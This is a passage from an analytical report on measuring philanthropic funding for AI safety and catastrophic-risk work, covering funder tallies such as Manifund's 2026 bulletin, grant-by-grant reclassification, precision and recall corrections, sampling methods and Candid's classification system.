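Maule replied that the labels in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file were misleading. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" was a subset of "Longtermism", and the file kept only one tag for a grant that had both. One such grant, of more than $13 million from March 2022, appeared in the file only as "Longtermism". Adding it back raises Open Philanthropy's AI total for those months about eightfold, to roughly $15 million, and removes most of the supposed gap with FTX. An analyst working from the website instead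 of the file would have found the grant under its AI tag.

Open Philanthropy had announced its 2022 grants only through about June, so the series uses a projection for the full year. In earlier years, 49% of Open Philanthropy's giving had dated from January to June, so Maule divided the 2022 figure by 0.49. Dividing the $42.5 million that the reader counted for longtermist causes in the same way gives about $87 million. But this method also scales up large one-off awards, as if similar amounts would follow. The March grant alone would add more than $13 million to the projection for the rest of the year.

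Maule didn't adjust for inflation. A reader objected that this understated the early years, and another posted a version adjusted with the consumer price index for the month of each grant. Inflation matters little in a two-year comparison but more in a series that covers a decade.

In November 2025 Jacco Rubens, who had found no summary newer than Maule's, published an update. Rubens converted all amounts to 2025 dollars, took GiveWell's figures from its grant database instead of its annual reports, kept the "Other" grants that Maule had left out, and removed double-counted money in a different way. To estimate totals for all of 2025, Rubens judged how many months of each funder's records were complete and scaled them up. For example, GiveWell's records seemed complete to the end of June, so Rubens dropped any later grants and doubled the total for the first six months.

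Rubens first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022. Commenters pointed out gaps in the data. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the estimate from the doubling rule, and Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Another analysis, which included Founders Pledge, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and many smaller sources, had found that giving rose between 2023 and 2024. Rubens added some of this data, no longer found a decline, and withdrew the conclusion.

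The fuller data made it harder to compare years. The added sources covered mainly 2024 and 2025, and Rubens had raised Open Philanthropy's figures for those years to allow for unpublished grants. Earlier years had no such correction, so part of any rise after 2023 comes from better coverage. Rubens's quick breakdown of the longtermist category suggested that AI was getting more money than in the previous five years or so, while other catastrophic risks were getting about the same. The breakdown used only Open Philanthropy's own grants and categories, so it can't show what happened across all funders.

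### The funder bulletin

By the time Manifund published its bulletin in July 2026, the field had more large funders, and several of them did not publish grant lists. The bulletin gave a 2025 figure and a 2026 projection for each funder but did not add them up. For Coefficient Giving, it combined the public lists of the AI fund and the GCR Opportunities fund, which came to about $400 million across 226 grants in 2025. The table shows the figures from July and from the 1 November update, in millions of dollars.

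| Funder | 2025, July edition | 2025, November edition | 2026 projection, July | 2026 projection, November | Basis of the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Public lists of two funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 350 | 200 | Post by a staff member |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 35 | 30 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 | Topic page on a forum |
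| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | 15 | 10 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Program announcement |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | Platform data |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | – | 1.2 | 3 | 4 | Grants database |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | No AI grants counted |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 | Began in 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | Grant list, rounded to zero |
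| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | 100 | No yearly figure |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | 10 | No yearly figure |
| Total | 541 | 566 | 1,793 | 1,852 | |

The July table gave only one amount each for the Tactical Opportunities Fund ($10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($3 million). These appear to be projections for 2026, since the table was sorted by expected giving for that year and both amounts fit the order. Reading them as 2025 figures would raise the July total from $541 million to $554 million.

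In the November edition, $451 million of the $566 million total, or 80%, comes from grant records. Almost all of that is from Coefficient Giving, which makes up 72% of the total. Another $100 million comes from statements about Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, and the last $15 million is an estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. An error in how Coefficient Giving labels or dates its grants could therefore outweigh the figures for several smaller funders. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total on the GCR Opportunities list fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, a drop larger than the entire Schmidt Sciences figure. Manifund suspects that Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants.

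Multi-year awards also affect this total, which counts BlueDot's three-year grant in full in 2025 instead of at about $8.5 million a year. Spreading every multi-year award over its term would also add the 2025 share of awards from earlier years, so the total could rise or fall.

The figures from statements vary more in scope. For funders that work on several causes, Manifund aims to count only AI safety grants. But its $30 million for Macroscopic Ventures comes from the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, which gives that sum for all the organisation's grants in 2025. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on the welfare of AI systems, so the amount for AI risk was probably lower. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million is the announced size of a program with 27 projects, and a later press release put it at "more than $10 million". Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it says it gave more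 than $30 million to at least 15 organisations in its first 18 months. Some of that may well belong to 2025, so the dash in its row doesn't mean zero.

The 2026 column consists mostly of plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, including biosecurity, while its 2025 figure covers only the AI fund and the GCR Opportunities fund. Because the scopes differ, the more than twofold increase between the two figures doesn't measure growth in its AI giving. By November, the same two funds had listed $286.9 million in grants for 2026, though their lists omitted some very large awards. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, based partly on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. As of November, the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants.

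Manifund's projection for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million because Manifund changed its method. In July, Manifund took the increase in the total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled it to cover a full year. In November, it used a $200 million target from Longview's hiring materials, which Longview has since taken down. If the website's total was accurate, the new projection leaves only about $23 million for the second half of the year.

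The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, so the July bulletin used $30 million, but the main round alone then recommended $63 million. Projections for several other funders also rose, and the November edition added Astralis and the GTR fund. These increases slightly outweighed a $150 million cut to the projection for Longview, so the overall projection rose by only 3% despite large changes in many of its parts. Only about $83 million of the new total, less than 5%, comes from published recommendations or from extrapolating grants already made.

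Manifund has also built a larger database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported in August that the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Automated programs regularly collect most of the data, which makes it much easier to follow a recipient across several funders than with the earlier spreadsheets. The sources include tax filings, recipients' disclosures and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, so the total includes more than philanthropy.

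Trace adds uncertainties of its own. Manifund warns that AI applied most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. Trace also includes rough estimates, marked as such, for funders that don't report their donations. It lists $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund over the fund's lifetime, but has individual grants for only 9% of that money.

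## Reading and reclassifying grants one by one, and measuring the errors

Some analysts sort grants by hand because the funder's tag is too broad for their question or misses money they want to count. For example, they can't get a figure for technical research from a tag that also covers policy. Missed grants are often easy to recognise. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI about $821,000 for a coworking space under its capacity-building tag, but the recipient's name shows that the money is for AI safety.

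A total can also conflict with what people in the field have seen. Rubens's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants in *Historical EA funding data* showed steady funding for catastrophic risks other than AI. A reader replied that several well-known organisations working on those risks had shrunk or closed, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster. The mismatch may come from the funders left out of the breakdown or from Open Philanthropy's categories, and checking the categories means reading the grants.

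Reading a title takes a few seconds, but many titles consist of the recipient's name and the words "general support". A description usually adds a sentence or two about the purpose. The recipient's website gives far more detail, but it describes the organisation as it is now, which may differ from how it was in the year of the grant.

### Splitting the AI tag

Tom Barnes (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's AI grants, mostly by title:

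1. He downloaded the grant list and kept the grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".
2. He divided these into policy and non-policy grants.
3. He gave each non-policy grant a focus area, such as evaluations, interpretability or field-building. Some grants went under "Multiple" or "Other".
4. He combined the focus areas into five clusters for his charts.

He counted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, up to late October. About $19 million of it, or 68%, was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Most of these grants came from one call for proposals. Without evaluations, the yearly figures were $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. The projection seems to scale up about $9 million from ten months to twelve, without adjusting for approved grants that weren't yet on the website.

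Barnes concluded that very few of the grants aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safely built. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded a lot of technical field-building under its capacity-building tag, and the filter's first step had removed grants with that tag. Excluding them changes the percentages as well as the total. Adding back just the $5.76 million that the MATS program received under that tag in May and June 2024 would lower the share for evaluations from 68% to 56%.

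A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy agreed that evaluations had received much of the money, but disputed the conclusion. The grantmaker argued that evaluations can show what a model is capable of and how fast models are improving, which may persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. Barnes had worried that evaluations would reveal dangerous systems without causing anyone to act. Coding the grants more carefully wouldn't settle this disagreement about how evaluations affect the world.

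Other critics questioned whether some of the benchmark grants were for safety. The forum user defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, noted that at least two had gone to professors who were developing AI agents, and so advancing AI's capabilities. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of language model agents. Accepting this objection would remove about $1.5 million, a small amount compared with the $19 million for evaluations. Excluding all the evaluation grants would remove two thirds of the technical total.

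Barnes acknowledged that his coding contained errors. Assigning a technical grant to the wrong research area leaves the $28 million technical total unchanged, but mistaking a policy grant for a technical one changes it, as does omitting a grant that never had the AI tag. The evaluation category is probably one of the more reliable, because its grant titles tend to include the word "benchmark". It is harder to tell from a title whether a university lab works on interpretability, robustness or both.

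### Grants with two causes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the purpose of most grants as general support, either for the recipient or for a named project, so *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses recipients' websites to classify the grants. It assigns some recipients two causes.

Its author estimated a range for each cause. The minimum counts only organisations that he was highly confident worked mainly or entirely on that cause. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had it as one of two causes. His best guess is the average of the two figures.

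| Cause | Minimum ($) | Maximum ($) | Midpoint ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28,167,000 | 30,623,950 | 29,395,475 |
| Biosecurity | 2,254,000 | 2,879,000 | 2,566,500 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 30,000 | 292,000 | 161,000 |
| Various | 1,324,000 | 2,893,950 | 2,108,975 |
| Sum | 31,775,000 | 36,688,900 | 34,231,950 |

Only the midpoints add up to the $34.2 million he classified, because they split the money for organisations with two causes equally between those causes and so count every dollar once. The minimums leave out these organisations, so their sum is too low by the $2,456,950 the organisations received. The maximums count that money in full under both causes, so their sum is too high by the same amount.

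The table's minimum and maximum for AI differ by $2,456,950, which equals all the money for two-cause organisations, so AI must have been one of the two causes in every case. The other cause was biosecurity for $625,000 of this money, another catastrophic risk for $262,000, and something in the "Various" row for the remaining $1.57 million.

AI's share of the total is 86% at the midpoint, with a range of 82% to 89%. That range covers only the organisations with two causes. It doesn't account for organisations with one cause that may be in the wrong row, although the author would be extremely surprised if corrections moved any share by more than a few percentage points. The AI row is also broader than most estimates' definition of AI risk. It presumably includes $170,000 for a responsible AI lab at Cornell University, which the fund supported through a track for work on fairness.

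Checking the sum against the funder's own total can reveal omissions. The fund reports recommending $34.33 million, and the amounts on its list add up to $34,334,950. The table's total is $103,000 lower, which is exactly the amount recommended for Forethought Research, so the table may have left out that organisation. The error is tiny, but the same check would catch a missing grant of any size.

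About $9.7 million of the recommendations, or 28%, were pledges to match other donors' gifts, payable only if those gifts arrived, so some of this money may never reach the recipients. The table breaks down what the fund recommended, and a breakdown of what it paid could look different.

### Fractional weights and automated sorting

Halving a grant is a simple form of fractional weighting. More generally, an analyst can estimate what fraction of each organisation's work belongs to the cause, multiply its grants by that fraction and add the results. For example, analysts of spending on the effective altruism movement have discounted research institutes' funding by 40 to 60% because only part of the institutes' work helped build the movement.

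Weights are most useful when a few mixed organisations receive a lot of money, but this is also when a bad guess causes the largest error. Good Ventures gave RAND $26.7 million in general support, and raising the weight on that money from a quarter to three quarters would add $13.4 million to the AI total. An analyst who doesn't know how RAND spent the money could defend either weight.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* ranks each grant's aims instead of estimating what percentage of the project each aim represents. It covers computer science grants from the US National Science Foundation between 2018 and 2022, and looks for research on "trustworthy AI", defined as interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. The analysts read each grant's title and abstract and gave it a primary aim and, where needed, a secondary and tertiary one. Grants with a trustworthy AI topic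 as the primary aim received roughly 10 to 15% of AI funding in a typical year. Including grants with such a topic as a secondary or tertiary aim raised the share to about 18% over the whole period. The two figures provide a low and a high estimate.

Language models can now do some of this reading. For *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to help sort about $2 billion that effective giving organisations moved in 2025. About 30%, or roughly $600 million, went to reducing global catastrophic risks. If Moore rounded that share to the nearest five percentage points, the dollar figure could be off by up to $50 million either way from rounding alone. The breakdown has no separate row for AI. Moore called it a rough look and gave no error rate, and the underlying spreadsheet isn't public.

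A language model makes it practical to classify every grant by its description instead of just its title. The model still needs a rule for what counts as AI risk, and a bad rule can produce the same errors across thousands of grants. Someone has to check a sample of the model's labels by hand, as with a funder's tags.

### Precision, recall and a corrected total

Precision and recall, both measured in dollars, describe how reliable a tag is. Precision is the share of tagged money that belongs to the cause, so a biosecurity grant tagged as AI lowers it. Recall is the share of money spent on the cause that has the tag, so an AI safety bootcamp grant tagged as something else lowers it.

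Together, the rates give a corrected total. The money that is both tagged and truly for the cause equals the tagged total multiplied by precision. The same money also equals the true total multiplied by recall. Setting these equal and dividing by recall gives:

**true total = tagged total × precision ÷ recall**

Suppose a funder's AI tag covers $100 million, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6. Then $90 million of the tagged money is for AI risk. This is 60% of what the funder spent on it, so the true total is $150 million. The tag wrongly includes $10 million and misses $60 million.

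Here, an error in the recall estimate would change the corrected total more than an equal error in precision. If recall were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the total would rise to $180 million, and if it were 0.7, the total would fall to about $129 million. Changing precision by the same amount, to 0.8 or 1.0, gives $133 million or $167 million. An analyst with limited time should probably spend most of it looking for missing grants.

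None of the totals described so far comes with measurements of both precision and recall, but the formula can be applied to some of them. Counting the whole Survival and Flourishing Fund round as AI money gives a recall of 1 within that fund and a precision of about 0.86, so it overstates the fund's AI spending by about 16%. For the Good Ventures grants of June 2025, where BlueDot's large award had a different tag, the AI tag's recall was about 0.52.

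The tagged total is correct when precision equals recall, because the money wrongly included then equals the money missed. Otherwise it is biased, even if the labels are very accurate. In *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates*, Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with 100,000 companies, 10,000 of which are online shops. A program that classifies the companies misses 1% of the shops and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other companies. It flags 9,900 real shops and 450 false ones, so its count of 10,350 is 3.5% too high. Classifying more companies doesn't reduce this percentage, and a longer grant list wouldn't remove the bias in a tagged total either.

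### Estimating both rates from a sample

Reading a random sample of the tagged grants is enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because any missed money is in untagged grants, so the analyst has to sample those too, ideally from everything the funder gave that year.

The Federation of American Scientists dealt with this by searching broadly before sampling. Its keywords included "machine learning" and "computer vision", and returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which weren't about AI. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year and removed the irrelevant ones as they read. They assumed the search had found nearly all the relevant grants, but a grant without any of the keywords could not enter the sample. The sample also contained few grants on small topics. Interpretability received about 2% of AI funding, which may mean only one or two grants in a sample of 100.

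Grants from private funders vary so much in size that a simple random sample could easily miss a $25 million award, or include it and make it represent hundreds of others. The usual remedy is to read every large grant and sample only the rest. The table shows how this could work for an invented funder that gave $300 million, of which $100 million had the AI tag.

| Group of grants | Total ($ millions) | Grants read | Share truly for AI risk | AI risk money ($ millions) |
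|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, $5 million or more | 50 | All | 100% | 50 |
| Tagged, under $5 million | 50 | Random sample | 80% | 40 |
| Not tagged, $5 million or more | 80 | All | 45% | 36 |
| Not tagged, under $5 million | 120 | Random sample | 20% | 24 |
| Total | 300 | | | 150 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9, and recall is 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. If each random sample contained 50 grants of similar size, the 95% margin of error would be about $5.5 million for the small tagged grants and $13 million for the small untagged ones. The estimated total would then be $150 million, plus or minus about $14 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small untagged grants, so any extra reading should start with them.

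Auditors can choose both large and small items in one step by sampling dollars instead of whole items. *Selection*, a guide to sampling methods, describes a version that picks dollars at a fixed interval. To pick 60 dollars from $300 million in grants, the interval is $5 million. Any grant larger than that is certain to be sampled, while a $1 million grant has a one in five chance.

Corrections based on very small samples can give impossible results. In another example from Meertens and colleagues, a program flags ten of 100 companies as online shops. In a test on ten companies, it misses 20% of shops and wrongly flags 40% of other companies. The standard correction then gives an estimate of minus 75 shops. They propose a Bayesian method that rules out impossible values, but an analyst with only a few hundred grants may find it easier to read more of them.

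For the sampled year, the last column of the table already contains the answer, so the formula is unnecessary. An analyst may want to use the rates to correct another year's total without reading more grants. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) compare two correction methods for this problem in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*. The calibration estimator uses the share of true cases among flagged items and among unflagged items, as the table does. The misclassification estimator uses the share of true cases that the program misses and the share of false cases that it flags. With a fresh random sample, the calibration estimator always has the smaller mean squared error.

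If AI's share of a funder's giving has grown since the sampled year, the calibration estimator gives a figure that is too low, and a larger sample from that year doesn't fix it. Suppose a tag is right 90% of the time, both for AI grants and for others, and AI's share rises by 20 percentage points. By the formula in the 2021 paper, the estimate will be at least seven points too low, an error of about $22 million on $300 million in equal-sized grants. The misclassification estimator largely avoids this bias, but only if the rates at which the program misses AI grants and wrongly flags others stay the same.

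Both conditions are doubtful for AI grants, because AI's share of giving has been rising and the labels changed in November 2025. An analyst shouldn't correct a 2026 total using precision and recall measured on the 2024 tags.

### Hard cases

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing which grants belong to the cause, but careful readers could disagree about some grants even if they knew all the facts.

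The most common example is general support for an organisation that works on several causes. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) puts a $1,995,425 grant entirely under the AI tag, though the institute, a research centre at Oxford, also worked on other risks and on broader questions about the long-run future. If AI took up half the institute's budget, the grant would add about $1 million to an estimate of spending on AI risk, but the full $2 million to an estimate of what Open Philanthropy's AI program gave.

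Sometimes the split between AI and other causes hasn't been decided when the funder makes the award. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and tagged the grant as AI. An analyst would have to find out how Matheny spent it. The subjects are known for a $653,072 grant to Tlön, which according to Open Philanthropy translates material on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. But splitting that grant equally among the three would assign about $218,000 to AI without any evidence that a third of the translations were about AI.

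More detailed records can remove the need to guess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, as the receiving charity for four of its 2025 recommendations, worth $1.09 million in total. The list also names the team or project behind each recommendation. Three of the four, accounting for 85% of the money, are for AI strategy, security or policy. An analyst who sorted only by receiving charity might count just half of the total as spending on AI risk.

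Grants can also be misclassified when a recipient changes its focus. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* considered only recipients' work from the last two years, because many past grantees had moved mainly or wholly into AI within a year or two. That suits a breakdown of one recent round, but applying the same labels to older rounds would misclassify grants made before a recipient changed focus. For example, an organisation might receive $500,000 a year from 2021 to 2025 and switch from nuclear risk to AI at the start of 2024. Classifying it by its current website would count all $2.5 million as AI spending, when only $1 million belongs there. This would overstate AI spending in the first three years and hide the increase in 2024. Labelling each grant by what the recipient was doing at the time avoids this, though a multi-year grant can still span the change.

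The long-disputed grant to OpenAI is also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records $30 million over three years under the AI tag, about 15 times the grant to the Future of Humanity Institute in the same month. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another board member.

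The whole $30 million belongs in a total for AI risk if grants are classified by the funder's purpose. If they are classified by the recipient's main activity, most of the money went to AI capabilities research, for which the Federation of American Scientists had a separate category. Fractional weights don't help much, because a weight based on OpenAI's research budget wouldn't measure the value of a board seat.

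The choice affects early estimates much more than recent ones. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had given more than $450 million through its AI program, so rejecting the OpenAI grant would lower the tag's precision by almost seven percentage points. The grant presumably contributed $10 million a year to the early 80,000 Hours estimate of $40 million, which would fall to about $30 million without it.

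## Data covering all foundations

The funders in Manifund's bulletin are all known for their interest in AI risk, but other foundations occasionally pay for the same work. For example, the Packard Foundation, which isn't in Manifund's table, has given $450,000 in two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists collaborate on reducing risks from AI. To find such grants without already knowing who made them, an analyst needs a source that covers every foundation.

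In the US, the closest thing to data covering all foundations is the annual tax return. Private foundations file Form 990-PF and most other tax-exempt organisations file Form 990, and both list the grants an organisation made. However, the returns become available slowly and contain little text about what each grant was for. According to Candid's *Grants data fact sheet*, grant data for a given year is mostly complete about two years after the year ends, so the 2025 data should be mostly complete around the end of 2027.

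A return also names the organisation that legally made the grant, which may not be the one that chose it. For example, a donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends grants. Herzog, Naik and Khan (2021) noted in *AIMS Philanthropy Project* that Open Philanthropy's grants typically came from such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Those grants would appear in the community foundation's return, among grants recommended by its many other donors and without Open Philanthropy's tags.

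Candid, the nonprofit that collects data on foundations, turns these returns into a searchable database. It processes about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion, and adds information from funders' own reports, websites and the news. When a funder sends a complete list of its grants, that list replaces the tax return. This usually improves the descriptions, but it also means one download can contain both payments and commitments. Most amounts in the database are payments, but funders that report directly may give the full value of a multi-year award, which Candid assigns to the year of the award. Outside the US, Candid relies mainly on funders and partners that volunteer their data, and it doesn't know what share of grants this covers.

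### Candid's subject codes

Candid labels grants and organisations with its Philanthropy Classification System, which has five facets. Each facet describes a different aspect of the grant.

| Facet | What it describes | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The field of work | Artificial intelligence |
| Population served | The people the work is for | Adults |
| Support strategy | How the money supports the work | General support |
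| Transaction type | The form of the payment | Cash grants |
| Organisation type | The kind of organisation | Universities and colleges |

The system grew out of the National Taxonomy of Exempt Entities (NTEE), which categorises nonprofits. According to the Urban Institute, a research organisation, a nonprofit gets its NTEE code when it applies for tax-exempt status. The code can therefore go out of date, and it does not describe individual grants. *Automating, Operationalizing and Productizing Journalistic Article Analysis* (2017) describes an attempt to match people with nonprofits using NTEE's 10 broad and 26 major groups. The groups were good for ruling out irrelevant organisations but much less useful for identifying an organisation's causes, especially if it had changed direction since its first filing. One of Candid's predecessors developed the new system in 2015 because NTEE "did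 not adequately capture the work of the sector" (Griñó, 2023, *Open for comment*).

Some funders supply Candid's codes with their data. Otherwise Candid applies them in four ways:

1. **Phrase matching.** Software looks for phrases in the grant description that match a code exactly or very closely. A grant described as "for general support" gets the general support code.
2. **Machine learning.** A classifier trained on grants that staff had coded by hand predicts codes from the grant's title, description and program area. Tax returns don't supply the title or program area, so these help only if the funder has shared them.
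3. **Manual review.** Staff read grants of $250,000 or more from 1,000 of the largest US funders, as well as grants for special projects.
4. **The recipient's codes.** If the text is too vague for any of these methods, the grant gets the codes of the organisation that received it.

Candid's staff review about 25,000 grants a year, worth $27 billion, which is less than 1% of the grants Candid processes but about 15% of the money. They may only apply a code if the text contains evidence for it. This makes the results more consistent but doesn't help them classify Good Ventures' $26.7 million grant to RAND for "general support". Phrase matching would identify the support strategy, but Candid would probably take the subject from RAND's own codes. Staff who knew that Good Ventures funds RAND's work on AI couldn't use that knowledge to code the grant, as an outside analyst could.

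As of January 2026, Candid apparently has no subject code that separates AI risk from AI in general. *Candid updates its taxonomy with community input* (Griñó, 2024) announced a new "Artificial intelligence" code in version three of the taxonomy, but no code for AI safety or risk. Under the previous version, AI work might have appeared only as "Computer science". Candid's *Taxonomy API Updates* (2026) still described version three as the latest, and Griñó expected the next update three to four years after the 2024 release. Until then, a grant for alignment research will get the same code as one for a farming chatbot.

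A future AI risk code would have to meet Candid's criteria for new terms, which include whether enough grants would get the code, whether the term is widely used, and whether a general audience would understand it. Trace, Manifund's larger database, has more than 4,500 AI safety grants. That may be enough to justify a code, but it is tiny beside the roughly 30 million transactions Candid had collected by late 2024. *Why Candid's Philanthropy Classification System is now open to all* (Ward, 2025) announced a licence that lets anyone adapt the system. Analysts could therefore add an AI risk code under "Artificial intelligence" without waiting for Candid, but they would have to sort the grants themselves.

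Analysts can at least use the new AI code to compare years, because Candid recodes its older data when it changes the system. For new terms, it also writes keyword searches to find grants that should get the code. This avoids the break that Open Philanthropy's renaming caused, although the same grant may still be coded differently in downloads from different dates. Griñó also noted that Candid's older products, GuideStar and Foundation Directory, would keep the previous version, so an analyst using one of them may not find an AI code.

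Even with a perfect subject code for AI, the total would be uncertain because one grant can have several subjects and Candid doesn't divide the money among them. Candid also leaves grants to other grantmakers out of its overall totals to avoid double-counting.

### Why high accuracy isn't enough

Software can sort nonprofits into broad groups quite reliably. Ji Ma, a researcher at the University of Texas, trained a classifier on NTEE codes. *Automated coding using machine learning and remapping the U.S. nonprofit sector* reports that the classifier was 90% accurate for nine broad categories and 88% accurate for 25 major groups. Ma also used it to give multiple codes to more than 439,000 nonprofits, and found many activities that the existing codes had missed. Multiple codes could help researchers find a small AI program at an organisation that mainly does something else.

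The same accuracy wouldn't carry over to AI risk. NTEE's broad groups have existed for decades and contain many organisations a classifier can learn from, while AI risk is a newer topic with far fewer examples. Ma's classifier also labels organisations instead of grants, so it could correctly label a university as educational without showing which of its grants are for AI safety.

Fine distinctions are hard to make even between well-established categories. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) examines how to assign businesses to the 664 classes in Spain's classification of economic activities. Experts find this hard because the boundaries between classes are blurry and many descriptions are incomplete or ambiguous. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective, which works on classifying nonprofits, expects machines to do poorly on codes that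 people find hard to apply. Grants for "AI governance" are similarly hard to classify, since the phrase could refer to catastrophic risk, hiring discrimination or both.

High overall accuracy can also hide complete failure on a rare topic. If AI risk receives 0.5% of all giving, a program that never uses the AI risk label classifies 99.5% of the money correctly but finds none of the AI risk grants.

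A program that does search for AI risk can overcount the spending. Suppose foundations give $100 billion, of which $0.5 billion is for AI risk. The program finds 90% of that $0.5 billion (its recall) and wrongly matches 1% of everything else. The table compares the result with that for an invented specialised funder, using the same error rates.

| | All foundations ($ millions) | Specialised funder ($ millions) |
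|---|---|---|
| Total giving | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly for AI risk | 500 | 400 |
| True matches | 450 | 360 |
| False matches | 995 | 6 |
| Total matched | 1,445 | 366 |

For all foundations, the matched total is almost three times the true figure, and only 31% of the matched money is for AI risk. For the specialised funder, the total is 8.5% too low, and 98% of the matched money is for AI risk. The program performs equally well on both datasets, but the data for all foundations contain far more unrelated money that it can match by mistake.

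An analyst could subtract the expected false matches, but would need to know their rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.9% and the analyst assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would be about $388 million instead of $500 million, which is 22% too low. It is safer to have the program list matches and then read them. Perfect reading would remove all the false matches and leave $450 million, which is 10% too low.

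### A keyword search of five sources

Herzog and colleagues combined searching and reading to estimate philanthropic funding for AI, machine learning and data science. For Open Philanthropy and the Rockefeller Foundation, they started with the most relevant focus area, then searched the remaining grants for keywords. They also looked up some recipients whose database entries were unclear. They had no such focus area to start from in their other sources, which were the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* (which reports on large donations), GuideStar's database of nonprofits, and a Google grant program.

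| Source | What the study counted | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Grants since 2012 | 167.0 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Grants since 2014 | 56.4 |
| *Chronicle of Philanthropy* | Donations reported in articles | 2,220 |
| GuideStar | Annual budgets of nonprofits | 121.5 |
| Google AI for Social Good | Awards to 20 organisations | 25.0 |

The study reports a combined total of $2,578,107,211, with 325 organisations across the five sources. The rows above add up to slightly more, and rounding explains only part of the difference.

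Searching for ordinary words can produce many irrelevant results. In GuideStar, a search for "machine" or "learning" returned 272,385 organisations, presumably including many schools. Requiring both words reduced this to 9,094. The final GuideStar list, which covered AI, machine learning and data science, had 188 organisations. Many of those didn't report a budget in the database, so the GuideStar figure is a minimum even for the organisations on the list.

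The $2.58 billion is meant to show the size of all philanthropy involving these technologies, including their development and use, so it isn't an estimate of spending on AI risk. The largest recipients include MIT, with $350 million, and an item called "Support Local Journalism", with $300 million from the Knight Foundation. Open Philanthropy's AI risk focus area accounted for $128 million, or 5% of the total.

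The figure adds almost a decade of Open Philanthropy's grants to one year of nonprofits' budgets, so it isn't a yearly figure either. It could also count the same money twice, once as a donation and once in a recipient's budget.

The search found another $13.85 million of AI-related grants in Open Philanthropy's "Global Catastrophic Risks" focus area. If all of that was for AI risk, the AI tag covered about 90% of the AI risk money in the two areas combined. The tag covered only about half of the AI money on the Good Ventures page from June 2025, so it seems to have been much more reliable in the early years, before the capacity-building program made such large AI grants.

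Keyword matches still need reading, because not every AI grant funds work on catastrophic risk. Gates Foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) describes a $114,000 grant to an organisation with AI in its name, for an index of how widely people use generative AI. Gates files it under "Data Infrastructure". A keyword search would find the grant, but measuring adoption isn't work on catastrophic risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) describes a $148 million program, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI to science and engineering. The Schmidts also fund the Schmidt Sciences safety program that Manifund counts at $10 million.

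### Rights, jobs and democracy

Reading the grants doesn't resolve every case, because some large foundations fund work on AI's harms without singling out catastrophe. Three programs account for much of the money in dispute.

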